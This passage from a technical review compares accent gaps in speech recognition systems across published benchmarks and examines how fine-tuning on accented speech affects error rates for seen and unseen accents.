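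The researchers' ranking of all the accents by mean degradation avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on picking a single accent. US English was among the three steadiest accents in each of the seven datasets that include it. Part of that steadiness will come from its low error rates, for the reason given above.

Some of the samples are very small, and one is unbalanced by gender. The spontaneous part of L2-ARCTIC has 22 recordings across six accents. It has no US speakers, so mainstream US English is represented only by recordings of one of the researchers. In OpenSLR83, the Irish speakers are all men, whereas half the clips for each of the other accents come from women. Weilinghoff (2025), in *Transcribing Diverse Voices*, found higher error rates for Whisper on all-male recordings than on all-female ones, so part of the Irish gap may be due to gender. The Speech Accent Archive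 is more reliable, with at least 20 speakers for each accent, and there the mean degradation was almost the same for Korean and US speakers.

The trend test could also easily miss a gradual decline, because with only 16 systems a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to count as significant. The six datasets without a significant decline are therefore poor evidence that the gap stayed the same.

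Another difficulty is that the systems differ in output method and purpose. A Vietnamese speaker in L2-ARCTIC read "without a doubt some of them have dinner engagements". Whisper large v2 transcribed this correctly, while MMS produced "wit dou a doubt some of them hapdiner engagements". MMS uses CTC and has no decoder like Whisper's, which rarely outputs non-words. MMS's developers prioritised language coverage and reported that Whisper did better on some standard benchmarks. Someone choosing a recogniser for English in 2023 had little reason to replace Whisper with MMS.

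Metzger and colleagues reply that they aimed to describe how the field as a whole serves different accents, and that developers themselves compare unlike systems by WER. Their reply is reasonable, and it matters to anyone who adopts a system for its language coverage. But the jumps of 45 and 65 points mix the effects of accent and output method. The much smaller changes for US speakers suggest that the two interact, with a recogniser that spells words as they sound doing tolerably well on familiar pronunciations but badly on unfamiliar ones.

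The most useful figure for a buyer would be the accent gap of the best system available at each date, but the 16-system comparison doesn't include it. The closest figure it gives is the 10-point gap that remained for the best system on Vietnamese speakers.

### Smaller gaps in other tests

Comparing sizes of one system removes some of these differences. Weilinghoff ran six Whisper models on 120 files from the International Corpus of English, half from Nigeria and half from Scotland. The files total about 25 hours and include broadcast news, parliamentary debates, lessons and court proceedings.

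| Whisper model | Nigeria, mean WER | Scotland, mean WER | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 54% | 32% | 22 |
| base | 45% | 29% | 16 |
| small | 36% | 27% | 9 |
| medium | 33% | 26% | 7 |
| large v2 | 30% | 26% | 4 |
| large v3 | 29% | 26% | 3 |

The difference between the two corpora shrank from 22 points to 3 as the models grew, which is the best evidence here that scale helps. A regression that controlled for recording quality, number of speakers and type of speech showed no significant difference between them. That result is less reassuring because WER ranged from nearly zero to over 100% across files. In the worst passages, Whisper invented text, often where the audio was poor, people talked over each other or a speaker switched to Nigerian Pidgin.

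The error rates are high partly because the linguists' reference transcripts include hesitations and false starts. Whisper tends to leave these out, and each omission counts as a deletion. Recognisers also handle some accents better than Scottish English, so a small difference between Nigerian and Scottish speakers could coexist with a larger one between Nigerian and American speakers.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports the WER of several systems on Common Voice recordings, grouped by accent, which allows a comparison with US speakers. The last column here is the Indian figure minus the US one. Granite Speech is a family of recognisers from IBM.

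| System | African | Indian | US | Indian–US gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 23.3% | 25.2% | 16.4% | 8.8 |
| Whisper small | 20.3% | 17.6% | 11.5% | 6.1 |
| Whisper medium | 11.5% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 4.4 |
| Whisper large v3 | 13.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 11.5 |
| Granite Speech 3.3, 2B | 10.0% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 2.1 |
| Granite Speech 3.3, 8B | 16.1% | 12.9% | 10.6% | 2.3 |

Every system had a lower WER than wav2vec 2.0 on all three accents, so recognition has improved in absolute terms for African and Indian speakers. But the gap did not shrink steadily. Whisper large v3 was better than the medium model on US speakers and nearly 6 points worse on Indian speakers. The larger Granite model was worse than the smaller one on all three accents.

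Whether the gap has narrowed also depends on how it is measured. With both wav2vec 2.0 and the smaller Granite model, Canadian speakers had the lowest WER (11.8% and 3.1%) and Indian speakers had the highest. The difference between the two groups was 13.4 points with wav2vec 2.0 and 7.3 with Granite, but the ratio rose from about 2 to more than 3 because errors on Canadian speech fell by a larger proportion. The difference in points is closer to what an Indian user would notice, because it is the number of extra errors per hundred words.

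In Common Voice, recordings of different accents can also differ in wording. *CARB* (Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by having speakers read the same short answers to questions, such as "In the ocean". The full dataset has 138 speakers from 54 countries, and three English tutors rated the strength of each speaker's accent. On average across eight recognisers, WER was roughly twice as high for speakers rated heavily accented as for those rated native, with the ratio ranging from 1.4 to 2.3 depending on the recogniser. Whisper large v3 had one of the lowest overall error rates, at 12.7%.

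The tutors also judged whether each recording from two of the speakers was acceptable. Whisper made errors on about 40% of the accented answers they accepted, and wav2vec 2.0 models on 71% to 80%, but these figures come from only 402 recordings. More than half of the test answers are single words, on which every system had a WER of at least 34%, though a native speaker's single words would cause some errors too. In this test, tutors and recognisers differ most clearly on isolated words, where neighbouring words can't make up for an unfamiliar vowel.

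Comparisons with a standard benchmark tend to show much larger gaps. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recorded 57 Nepali speakers and measured a WER of 38.15% for Whisper large, compared with the 3% its developers report for clean American audiobooks. Accent is not the only cause of this difference, as the researchers warn, and the same is true of the comparison between EdAcc and audiobooks. They also used another AI system, Gemini, to produce the reference transcripts for the spontaneous recordings, so part of the WER on those recordings measures disagreement between Gemini and Whisper.

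### Synthesised voices and equal transcripts

The smallest gaps come from a test with artificial voices. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) studied speech language models, which take audio as input and can reply like a chatbot. They picked two EdAcc speakers, one man and one woman, for each of six accents, and used voice cloning to make each voice ask the same 40 questions. Two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed every accent with a WER between 5.8% and 9.1%. Both had their lowest WER on the Eastern European voices, not the US ones. A third model, LFM2-Audio, sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, so its error rates don't show how well it handles accents.

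Whisper small's results in the same table are evidence against the explanation that the newest models have learned to cope with accents. This older and much smaller model had a WER between 10.8% and 11.5% on all six cloned accents. On human recordings it does much worse on some accents than on others: 17.6% for Indian and 11.5% for US speakers on Common Voice, and 36% for Nigeria against 27% for Scotland in Weilinghoff's files. The cloning program therefore probably weakened the accents. When the researchers asked the three speech language models to name the accent, 171 of 180 answers were "Mainstream US English", which fits with weak accents, though the models may simply be bad at the task.

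The synthetic audio is the most likely cause of the small gaps. Scripted reading alone can't explain them, because people also read from a script in CARB, the Speech Accent Archive and most of L2-ARCTIC and ALLSSTAR, where differences between accents are large. The cloned voices asked ordinary questions in full sentences, which are easier to predict than CARB's single words. But L2-ARCTIC uses full sentences too, and the best of the 16 systems still had a 10-point gap on them. Having the original speakers read the same 40 questions would test whether the synthetic audio is the cause.

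A model that transcribes two accents equally well may still treat their speakers differently. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues also had eighteen people compare the models' replies to the cloned voices without knowing which voice had asked the question. The raters found the replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices less helpful than those to US voices, but with two voices per accent, this could reflect the particular speakers. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI models that assess people in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. The accent gap in WER can't be measured from such scores, which can differ because a model misheard some speakers or because it judged their voices differently.

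### British accents in a banking assistant

The accent gap can also depend on how a company deploys a recogniser. Researchers at NatWest, a British bank, built CavaBench, a set of spoken questions about personal finance such as "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" For this benchmark, described in *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), 90 people read the questions aloud in a quiet setting. The researchers grouped the speakers by self-reported accent, then added noise, echo, competing voices and telephone distortion to copies of the recordings. The table shows WER averaged over the clean and degraded versions, for systems that the bank had not adapted. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest group WERs.

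| System | Southern English | Scottish | Other British | Non-British | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second chunks | 12.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 12.8% | 9.4 |
| Cohere | 15.8% | 14.8% | 16.1% | 14.5% | 1.6 |
| Parakeet | 16.7% | 15.5% | 18.2% | 16.2% | 2.7 |
| Whisper Turbo | 18.2% | 16.1% | 17.8% | 14.9% | 3.3 |
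| Distil-Whisper | 17.7% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 |
| Nemotron, longer look-ahead | 17.4% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 18.1% | 2.3 |
| Nemotron, shorter look-ahead | 18.8% | 19.4% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 3.3 |

Most of the spreads between accents are small, and southern English, the standard accent in OpenSLR83, often has one of the higher error rates. Part of the reason may be that the figures are averaged over recording conditions. WER was 6.0% on the clean recordings and 28.6% under the worst conditions, so noise caused most of the errors and may have masked the effect of accent. The groups are also broad. "Other British" combines about 20 Northern Irish, Welsh, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands speakers, so a system could do badly on one of these accents without much effect on the group's error rate.

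Qwen3-ASR's word error rate on Scottish speech was 11.4% when it processed whole recordings and 22.2% when it received the audio one second at a time, as a live assistant would. For the other groups, the rate rose by only 1 to 3 points. The speakers, words and model were identical, so the extra Scottish errors must come from the way the audio was fed in, and a test on whole recordings would have missed them.

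Haq and colleagues also checked whether transcription errors changed what the assistant did. A language model turned each transcript into a structured request, or tool call, with five fields such as the time period and the comparison to make. They counted a call as correct only if all five fields were right. Across the systems, the correlation between WER and the share of correct calls was −0.93, so WER is a good guide to which system will work best overall. For Scottish speakers it was only −0.29. Qwen3-ASR's chunked version accounts for most of the weaker correlation, since many of its errors were inserted filler words that left the financial terms intact.

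Some errors do far more damage than their small effect on WER suggests. Several systems transcribed "60" as "sixteen" or "six", which counts as a single substitution. The assistant would then give a customer their total spending over the wrong number of days, with nothing to alert them to the mistake.

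## Fine-tuning on some accents and testing on others

Developers can fine-tune a released recogniser on transcribed recordings of accented speech. This usually lowers the error rate for the accents in the recordings. It also changes the error rate for other speakers, sometimes lowering it and sometimes raising it.

### Full fine-tuning and forgetting

Full fine-tuning updates all or nearly all the pretrained weights. With wav2vec 2.0, engineers usually freeze the small convolutional network that processes the waveform and use the CTC loss to train the Transformer and a new output layer that predicts letters. With Whisper, they train the encoder and decoder together to minimize −log p(Y | X), where p(Y | X) is the probability the attention decoder assigns to the correct transcript Y given the audio X.

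Each training step changes the weights by

θ ← θ − η u

where θ stands for the weights, u is an update computed from the loss on a batch of recordings, and η is the learning rate. With the usual optimiser, AdamW, a weight moves by roughly η or less at each step. A small η therefore keeps the network close to its pretrained state. Bagat and colleagues started at 0.00001 when they fine-tuned all of Whisper small. Thai and colleagues used the same rate for wav2vec 2.0, but first trained the letter layer alone for one pass through the data. That layer starts out untrained, and its early mistakes could otherwise disrupt the encoder.

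Fine-tuning can make a model worse at speech it used to transcribe well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss covers only the new recordings, so it does not penalise changes that harm transcription of speech the model already handled. For example, if the new recordings come from Vietnamese speakers who often drop the final consonant of "like", the model can lower the loss by learning to write "like" for something that sounds closer to "lie". It may then also write "like" when an American says "lie".

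In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech models (Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed) on 250,000 recordings in five Chinese dialects, testing them on Mandarin during training to track forgetting. Each run took 391 steps.

- At a learning rate of 0.00001, FireRed improved on the dialects and its Mandarin barely changed. The other two models lost some accuracy on Mandarin.
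- At 0.0001, errors on both the dialects and Mandarin shot up within the first few steps. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed recovered and ended up about as good on the dialects as at the lower rate, but they remained worse on Mandarin. MiMo-Audio did not recover.
- At 0.001, all three models stayed worse than they had been before fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues changed the first 70 steps so that Qwen3-ASR and FireRed avoided the early collapse at a learning rate of 0.0001, but Mandarin errors still rose later, towards the level of the ordinary run. Fine-tuning can therefore cause forgetting without any sudden failure, and the only way to find out is to test on the kind of speech the model handled before.

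Wang and colleagues updated only the text decoder and still saw forgetting, so freezing the encoder does not prevent it. Updating the encoder may cause more. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) compares the two approaches in a recogniser adapted to Pacific languages. Updating only the decoder gave an English WER of 18.3% and a CER of 34.7% on Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu. Updating only the encoder gave a higher English WER, 31.3%, but a lower Lelepa CER, 29.9%. An accent is a smaller change than a new language, but it mainly affects the sounds, so developers who adapt a recogniser to an accent probably face a similar trade-off.

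One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for the old speech. Elastic weight consolidation adds a term to the loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of weight i before fine-tuning, F_i estimates how much the old performance depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (2025), models trained with this method or a similar one kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and they still learned from new recordings. The study used children's speech, so the methods' value for accents is less certain. Another option is to update only a small part of the model.

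The simplest remedy is to keep familiar speech in the training data. Aksënova and colleagues mixed about 45 hours of accented speech from public sources into their fine-tuning data. WER fell from 28.8% to 20.4% on accented speech and stayed at 6.7% on a control set of short user queries without strong accents. The researchers describe the added recordings as matching the accented test, so the 8.4-point gain measures improvement on similar accents, not new ones. The single control set of short queries could also miss losses on longer speech.

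### Known speakers, new speakers and new accents

Shibano, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Speech Technology for Everyone*, measured how far gains carry over between accents. They used L2-ARCTIC, which has four speakers for each of six first languages and about an hour of speech from each speaker. Their starting point was a large English-only wav2vec 2.0 model that had already learned to transcribe audiobooks. Sullivan, Shibano and Abdul-Mageed (2022), in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English with Transfer Learning*, extended the work with a language model. The figures below are without one. The experiments had three conditions:

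- **Known speakers.** All 24 speakers contributed to both training and testing, with different recordings in each. Fine-tuning cut WER from 12.5% to 9.3%.
- **New speakers.** The researchers trained on three speakers of each accent and tested on the fourth, rotating the speakers. WER fell from 12.5% to 10.0%.
- **A left-out accent.** They trained on five accents and tested on the sixth. Averaged over the six accents, WER fell from 12.4% to 10.6%.

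New speakers with familiar accents got almost four-fifths of the gain, and speakers with unfamiliar accents got about three-fifths. The next table breaks this down by first language.

| First language | No fine-tuning | Known speakers | Accent left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 23.3% | 15.1% | 18.8% |
| Mandarin | 14.9% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Arabic | 11.0% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Spanish | 10.5% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
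| Korean | 8.2% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| Hindi | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.7% |

Recognition was just as accurate for Spanish speakers when the training data included none of them. Training on other accents also helped with Vietnamese speakers, but including Vietnamese speakers lowered their error rate by a further 3.7 points. Training on the other five accents gave almost no improvement for Hindi speakers.

Differences between individual speakers make these figures less reliable than they look. When Shibano and colleagues trained on three Vietnamese speakers and tested on the fourth, WER averaged 14.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Among ten speakers with known scores on TOEFL, an English proficiency test, those with higher scores tended to have lower WER before fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.77). An accent may therefore look hard to recognize partly because its four speakers are less fluent.

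A more recent experiment also supports carry-over to new speakers. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 500 synthetic recordings imitating a single speaker reduced WER for three other speakers of Indian English from 25–26% to 16–20%. Fine-tuning on real accented recordings reduced it to 11–12%.

### Which accents help each other

Shibano and colleagues also fine-tuned on one accent at a time, with only about five hours of speech per accent, and tested each model on all six accents. The last row of the table shows a control model fine-tuned on four US speakers reading the same prompts. All figures are WER in percent.

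| Fine-tuned on | Vietnamese | Mandarin | Arabic | Spanish | Korean | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.3 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Vietnamese | 12.1 | 13.6 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Mandarin | 20.4 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| Arabic | 23.9 | 14.9 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Spanish | 20.7 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Korean | 20.1 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
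| Hindi | 26.2 | 18.4 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| US English | 28.8 | 19.3 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Each accent's WER fell most when the model was fine-tuned on recordings of that accent, with relative reductions of 28% to 48%. Fine-tuning on Vietnamese recordings nearly halved WER for Vietnamese speakers and lowered it slightly for Mandarin and Spanish speakers, but raised it by 2.1 points for Arabic speakers and 2.7 points for Hindi speakers. When the model was fine-tuned on one accent and tested on another, WER fell in 12 of the 30 pairings, rose in 16 and stayed about the same in two.

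The largest gains were between Mandarin and Korean accents. Fine-tuning on Korean-accented English cut errors on Mandarin speakers by 18%, and fine-tuning on Mandarin-accented English cut errors on Korean speakers by 17%. Sullivan and colleagues compared the pattern of gains and losses for each accent and found positive correlations among Mandarin, Korean and Vietnamese, though they had only six accents to compare. A possible reason, which they did not test, is that all three languages allow few consonants at the end of a syllable, so their speakers may simplify English word endings in similar ways.

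Hindi was the exception. Fine-tuning on Hindi recordings raised the WER for every other accent by 1.4 to 3.5 points, and fine-tuning on other accents raised it for Hindi speakers. The Hindi row resembles the US row. Hindi speakers also had the lowest WER before any fine-tuning, so one explanation is that recordings the model already handles well teach it little about harder accents and make it specialise. Bagat and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Whisper with LoRA, which changes far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Every left-out accent benefited except Hindi.

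Fine-tuning on no single accent helped Arabic or Hindi speakers, but fine-tuning on the mixture of five other accents lowered their error rates a little. The mixture had five times as many speakers as any single accent and correspondingly more hours of speech, so the improvement could come from the variety of accents or from the amount of data.

How closely two languages are related is a poor guide to which recordings will help. In *Dialect Matters* (2026), a study of language varieties in India, small amounts of dialect speech often helped at least as much as larger amounts of a more closely related standard language. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) found no strong link between WER on L2 English and how different the speaker's first language is from English. In that study, fine-tuning improved results for most accents on Whisper and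 on Seamless, a multilingual model from Meta, but Urdu-accented and Indian English remained difficult for Seamless.

### What native speakers lose

Fine-tuning on all six accents made Shibano and colleagues' model worse on LibriSpeech. WER rose from 1.9% to 2.8% on the clean part and from 3.9% to 6.4% on the harder part. When Sullivan and colleagues added a language model, the fine-tuned model still did worse, with WERs of 2.5% and 5.4% against 1.8% and 3.7% for the original.

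Some of this loss is unrelated to accent. Fine-tuning on the four US speakers also raised LibriSpeech WER, to 2.3% on the clean part and 5.0% on the harder part, nearly half the increase from fine-tuning on accented speech. The model trained on L2 speakers also got better at US speakers reading L2-ARCTIC's type of sentence, with WER falling from 2.2% to 1.9%. It had moved away from audiobooks and towards the material in its new training data, rather than becoming worse at American pronunciation in general.

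Bagat and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of Whisper small reduced its WER on L2-ARCTIC from 13.8% to 12.2%, for new speakers and new sentences, but raised it on native speech (clean LibriSpeech) from 5.8% to 7.9%. The fully fine-tuned model was also worse than the original on accents left out of training, whereas all six left-out accents improved with wav2vec 2.0. LoRA fine-tuning on the same recordings helped most of the left-out accents, so the recordings were useful and the damage from full fine-tuning probably came from how much of Whisper the researchers changed.

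### African-accented English

Olatunji and colleagues used the 173 hours of training speech in AfriSpeech-200 to fine-tune Whisper medium and a version of XLSR-53 that could already transcribe English. They compared the fine-tuned models with the originals and with services from Microsoft (Azure), Amazon (AWS) and Google. The table gives WER on the AfriSpeech-200 test set and on clean LibriSpeech.

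| System | General text | Clinical text | All AfriSpeech-200 | LibriSpeech, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53, original | 50.6% | 65.0% | 57% | 10.0% |
| XLSR-53, fine-tuned | 27.9% | 30.8% | 29% | 31.4% |
| Whisper medium, original | 27.6% | 39.2% | 33% | 16.6% |
| Whisper medium, fine-tuned | 19.2% | 24.2% | 21% | 41.8% |
| Azure | 34.0% | 44.4% | 39% | not reported |
| AWS | 35.4% | 53.6% | 44% | not reported |
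| Google | 53.4% | 62.4% | 57% | 13.2% |

Fine-tuned Whisper had by far the lowest error rates on African speech, and fine-tuning roughly halved XLSR-53's errors. Fine-tuning lowers errors by teaching a model AfriSpeech-200's transcription conventions as well as its accents. The dataset's speakers read punctuation marks aloud, and its transcripts keep numbers as digits, so a model that writes "full stop" in words or spells out "130" is marked wrong even if it recognises the speech correctly.

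The same problem affects the LibriSpeech column. Whisper's developers report a WER of about 3% for Whisper large on clean LibriSpeech, so the 16.6% for the original Whisper medium probably reflects formatting more than misheard words. The rise to 41.8% may overstate the forgetting for the same reason. Some forgetting probably did occur, though, because the researchers trained for ten passes through the data at a peak learning rate of 0.00025, 25 times the rate Bagat and colleagues used.

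Fine-tuning also seems to help a lot on unseen accents, though some of them overlap with accents in the training data. Among accent labels with no training recordings, it cut Whisper's errors by 44% on average for the 20 with the most test recordings. Speakers typed in their own labels, so "Yoruba, hausa" counts as unseen even though the training data contains more than 14,000 Yoruba clips and 5,000 Hausa clips. WER for that label fell from 46.2% to 13.3%. "Ijaw(nembe)" is also among the 20, and both Ijaw and Nembe are in the training data. Others, such as Jukun (18.2% to 12.2%), have no such obvious overlap.

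Including an accent in the training data did not guarantee an improvement on it either. Nigerian recordings make up about two-thirds of AfriSpeech-200, and fine-tuning on this dataset made Whisper worse on several accents from outside Nigeria. WER rose from 14.2% to 21.1% for Afrikaans speakers and from 21.6% to 31.1% for Kinyarwanda speakers. Whisper already did fairly well on these accents before fine-tuning.

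Newer systems still have trouble with African accents. On a set of short recordings in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), the error rate was 36.6% for Whisper large v3 and 40.6% for Google's Chirp 3, compared with 16.0% for Intron's Sahara V2. Intron has far more African speech to train on than most developers, since the AfriSpeech-200 recordings it supplied are only 7% of its full collection. This may explain part of the gap, but the systems also differ in other ways.

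### Accent, recording style or sentences

Fine-tuning data usually resembles the test data in more than accent. The two sets may share a subject, a microphone or a way of transcribing hesitations, and sometimes even the same sentences. One way to separate the effect of accent from these others is to fine-tune on recordings that match the test data in everything except accent.

Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, used JASMIN-CGN, a corpus of children, older people and non-native speakers reading aloud and talking to a machine. They fine-tuned Whisper large v2 on each group separately, and then on all groups together. The table gives the WER for each combination of training and test groups.

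| Fine-tuned on | Non-native adults | Non-native children | Native children | Native older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1% | 38.5% | 26.1% | 28.7% |
| Non-native adults | 14.0% | 27.6% | 24.3% | 24.1% |
| Non-native children | 26.1% | 13.1% | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| Native children | 28.4% | 26.7% | 5.5% | 23.2% |
| Native older people | 28.2% | 29.2% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| All groups | 14.0% | 10.9% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

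Fine-tuning on non-native adults cut WER for that group by 28 points. Fine-tuning on native older people, who have no foreign accent, cut the same group's WER by 14 points, so half the improvement came from something other than learning foreign accents. The researchers suggest a "corpus effect", in which the model gets used to the corpus's short, spontaneous sentences. The model may also have learned the transcribers' habits, such as including words that speakers cut short, which Whisper often leaves out.

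Training on non-native children brought the non-native adults' error rate to 26.1%, only about two points better than training on either native group. So non-native speech from other people helped little more than native speech from the same corpus. Training on the adults themselves lowered the error rate by another 12 points, which could reflect their accents, their age or their individual voices. Shekoufandeh and colleagues divided the data into ten parts for testing but do not mention keeping each speaker in a single part, so the same voices may appear in both the training and test data.

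In L2-ARCTIC, by contrast, fine-tuning on native speakers raised the average error rate for L2 speakers from 12.5% to 16.0%. The starting model probably explains the difference. The wav2vec 2.0 model had trained on audiobooks, many of them from Project Gutenberg, the online library that also supplied L2-ARCTIC's sentences. It had little left to learn about that style of text, so its gains from fine-tuning on L2 speakers are better evidence that it learned accents. A weakness of L2-ARCTIC is that all its speakers read the same sentences. Without a language model, Thai and colleagues' fine-tuned WavLM large had a WER of 18.6% on new sentences in familiar accents, but 12.2% on unfamiliar accents, where the sentences overlapped with training.

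Fine-tuning on many accents can make recognition worse if the recordings are a different kind of speech from the target. *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) recorded 3.9 hours of three researchers, from Australia, India and northern China, discussing papers on language technology. Fine-tuning Whisper on GLOBE, a large English corpus with many accents, made it worse on these discussions at all four model sizes. For the medium model, WER rose from 13.5% to 15.8%, and further fine-tuning on the discussions reduced it to 4.5%. Because there was only one speaker per accent, this gain combines the effects of accent, voice, technical vocabulary and conversational style.

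To adapt Nemotron, a small recogniser for live speech, for NatWest's banking assistant, Haq and colleagues fine-tuned it on financial questions that people with various British accents had asked over telephone-like connections. With the longer look-ahead, its overall WER fell from 18.2% to 16.1%, and the spread between accent groups narrowed from 2.3 points to 1.5. WER fell by 1.5 points for non-British speakers, 1.6 for southern English speakers, 2.2 for Scottish speakers and 3.0 for the group of other British accents. The 1.5-point improvement that even non-British speakers saw probably came from matching the subject matter and sound quality, so the extra 0.7 to 1.5 points for Scottish and other British speakers is a reasonable estimate of what matching their accents added. The same recordings helped Parakeet less when the bank adapted it through a small add-on module. Its overall WER fell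 only from 16.6% to 16.5%, with an improvement of 1.1 points for the other British accents but a loss of 0.4 points for non-British speakers.

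## Which training recordings help with unseen accents

A team with the budget for five hours of transcribed speech could record five people for an hour each or fifteen people for twenty minutes each, and the speakers could share one accent or have several. Most fine-tuning studies, including Shibano and colleagues', change several of these things at once, so their separate effects are unclear. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, varied the number of speakers, the minutes per speaker and the number of accents one at a time.

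### Speakers and minutes

The researchers fine-tuned the smaller version of MMS, Meta's multilingual encoder, on English, Spanish and Mandarin. In this part of the study, all the training speakers of a language shared one accent, and the test speakers had accents absent from the training data. The English training speech came from audiobooks and the English test speech from L2-ARCTIC. For most settings, the researchers trained three models, each on a different random set of speakers, and averaged the results. Within each row of the table, the total amount of speech is fixed, so more speakers means less speech from each. The last three columns give CER.

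| Training speech | Test accents | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English, 300 minutes | Six L2 accents | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Mexican Spanish, 300 minutes | Four accents of Spain | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin from Anhui province, 150 minutes | Seven other provinces | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Going from 5 to 15 English speakers removed about 9% of the errors. Nearly all of that gain came from the first five extra speakers, and the 0.2-point gain from the last five is about as large as the variation between runs. Recruiting someone new usually costs more than keeping a volunteer for another ten minutes, so a team might reasonably stop at ten speakers.

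The 20-point fall in Mandarin CER is the most striking result but the least informative about accents. A recogniser that gets 40% to 60% of characters wrong has barely learned the Mandarin writing system, which has thousands of characters. With five hours of Mandarin speech instead of two and a half, adding speakers lowered CER only from 23.1% to 21.3%. Doubling the amount of speech therefore helped far more than tripling the number of speakers.

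Extra recording time from the same people also helped with unseen accents when there were at least five speakers, but not when there was only one. Yong and colleagues trained English models on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American reader. As the hours increased, CER kept falling on two test sets with accents like the reader's, but stayed at around 20% on L2-ARCTIC. Training on a total of five hours from fifteen speakers lowered the L2-ARCTIC CER to 15.6%. Unfamiliar text cannot explain why the single-reader models did not improve on L2-ARCTIC, because they did improve on L1-ARCTIC, in which Americans read the same kind of sentences.

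More varied text probably explains little of any benefit from adding speakers, even though audiobook readers read different books. Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, drew ten-hour samples from LibriSpeech with between 24 and 251 speakers. The sample with the most speakers had 13,098 distinct words, only 8% more than the one with the fewest.

Their results also suggest that the value of extra speakers depends on the test. They fine-tuned large wav2vec 2.0 models, pretrained on about 430 hours of audiobooks, and tested them on the harder part of LibriSpeech's development set. With ten hours of transcribed speech, going from 24 to 251 speakers lowered WER from 24.4% to 21.7%, and more than half of that gain came from the first 36 extra speakers. Keeping 251 speakers but going from ten hours to 50 lowered it further, to 15.9%. On this mostly unaccented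 speech, five times the hours helped more than about ten times the speakers. Extra hours also helped with familiar accents in Yong and colleagues' single-reader experiment.

Hours alone can give a misleading idea of how well a corpus covers an accent. In *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS*, Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2025) counted the speakers behind each English accent label in Common Voice. The 95.9 hours labelled as German-accented came from three people, while the 7.7 hours from the Philippines came from 83. The labels are also unreliable, because some non-native speakers describe their accent as American. When the researchers ran a model that guesses a speaker's location from the sound of their speech, it placed only about half of the hours labelled "US" in the United States, though the model also makes mistakes, particularly with Scottish and Irish speakers.

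### Adding accents to the mixture

Yong and colleagues then fixed the number of speakers and the minutes from each, and varied the number of accents from one to five. For each accent they added, they replaced one speaker of the main accent. The English models trained on an hour of speech from each of 20 speakers, so the most diverse set had 16 Americans and one speaker each from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. As accents were added, CER on unseen accents fell slightly and then rose in English and Spanish, and did not improve in Mandarin. The researchers conclude that teams should prioritize adding speakers over adding accents.

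This finding applies to a narrow case. Even the most diverse English mixture was 80% American, and one speaker per accent is too few to separate the accent from the person. The researchers chose this imbalance to match existing corpora. In GLOBE, a corpus drawn from Common Voice, American and English accents make up nearly 95% of the recordings. A team planning new recordings doesn't have to copy this imbalance.

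The added English accents were also all native, while the test speakers were L2 speakers from six other language backgrounds. A New Zealander's speech contains few examples of how Vietnamese speakers pronounce the ends of English words. The Spanish and Mandarin experiments are fairer in this respect, because the added and test accents were both regional. But they had only 15 speakers each, and so at most four from outside the main accent.

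In Shibano and colleagues' experiments with single-accent models, replacing all the native speakers with L2 speakers usually lowered WER on unseen accents. They tested each L2 model on the five accents it had not trained on, and it had a lower WER than the model fine-tuned on US speakers in 26 of 30 comparisons. All the models were fine-tuned on the same number of speakers and the same text, so the choice of accents matters, at least when it changes the whole training set.

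### Choosing accents close to the target

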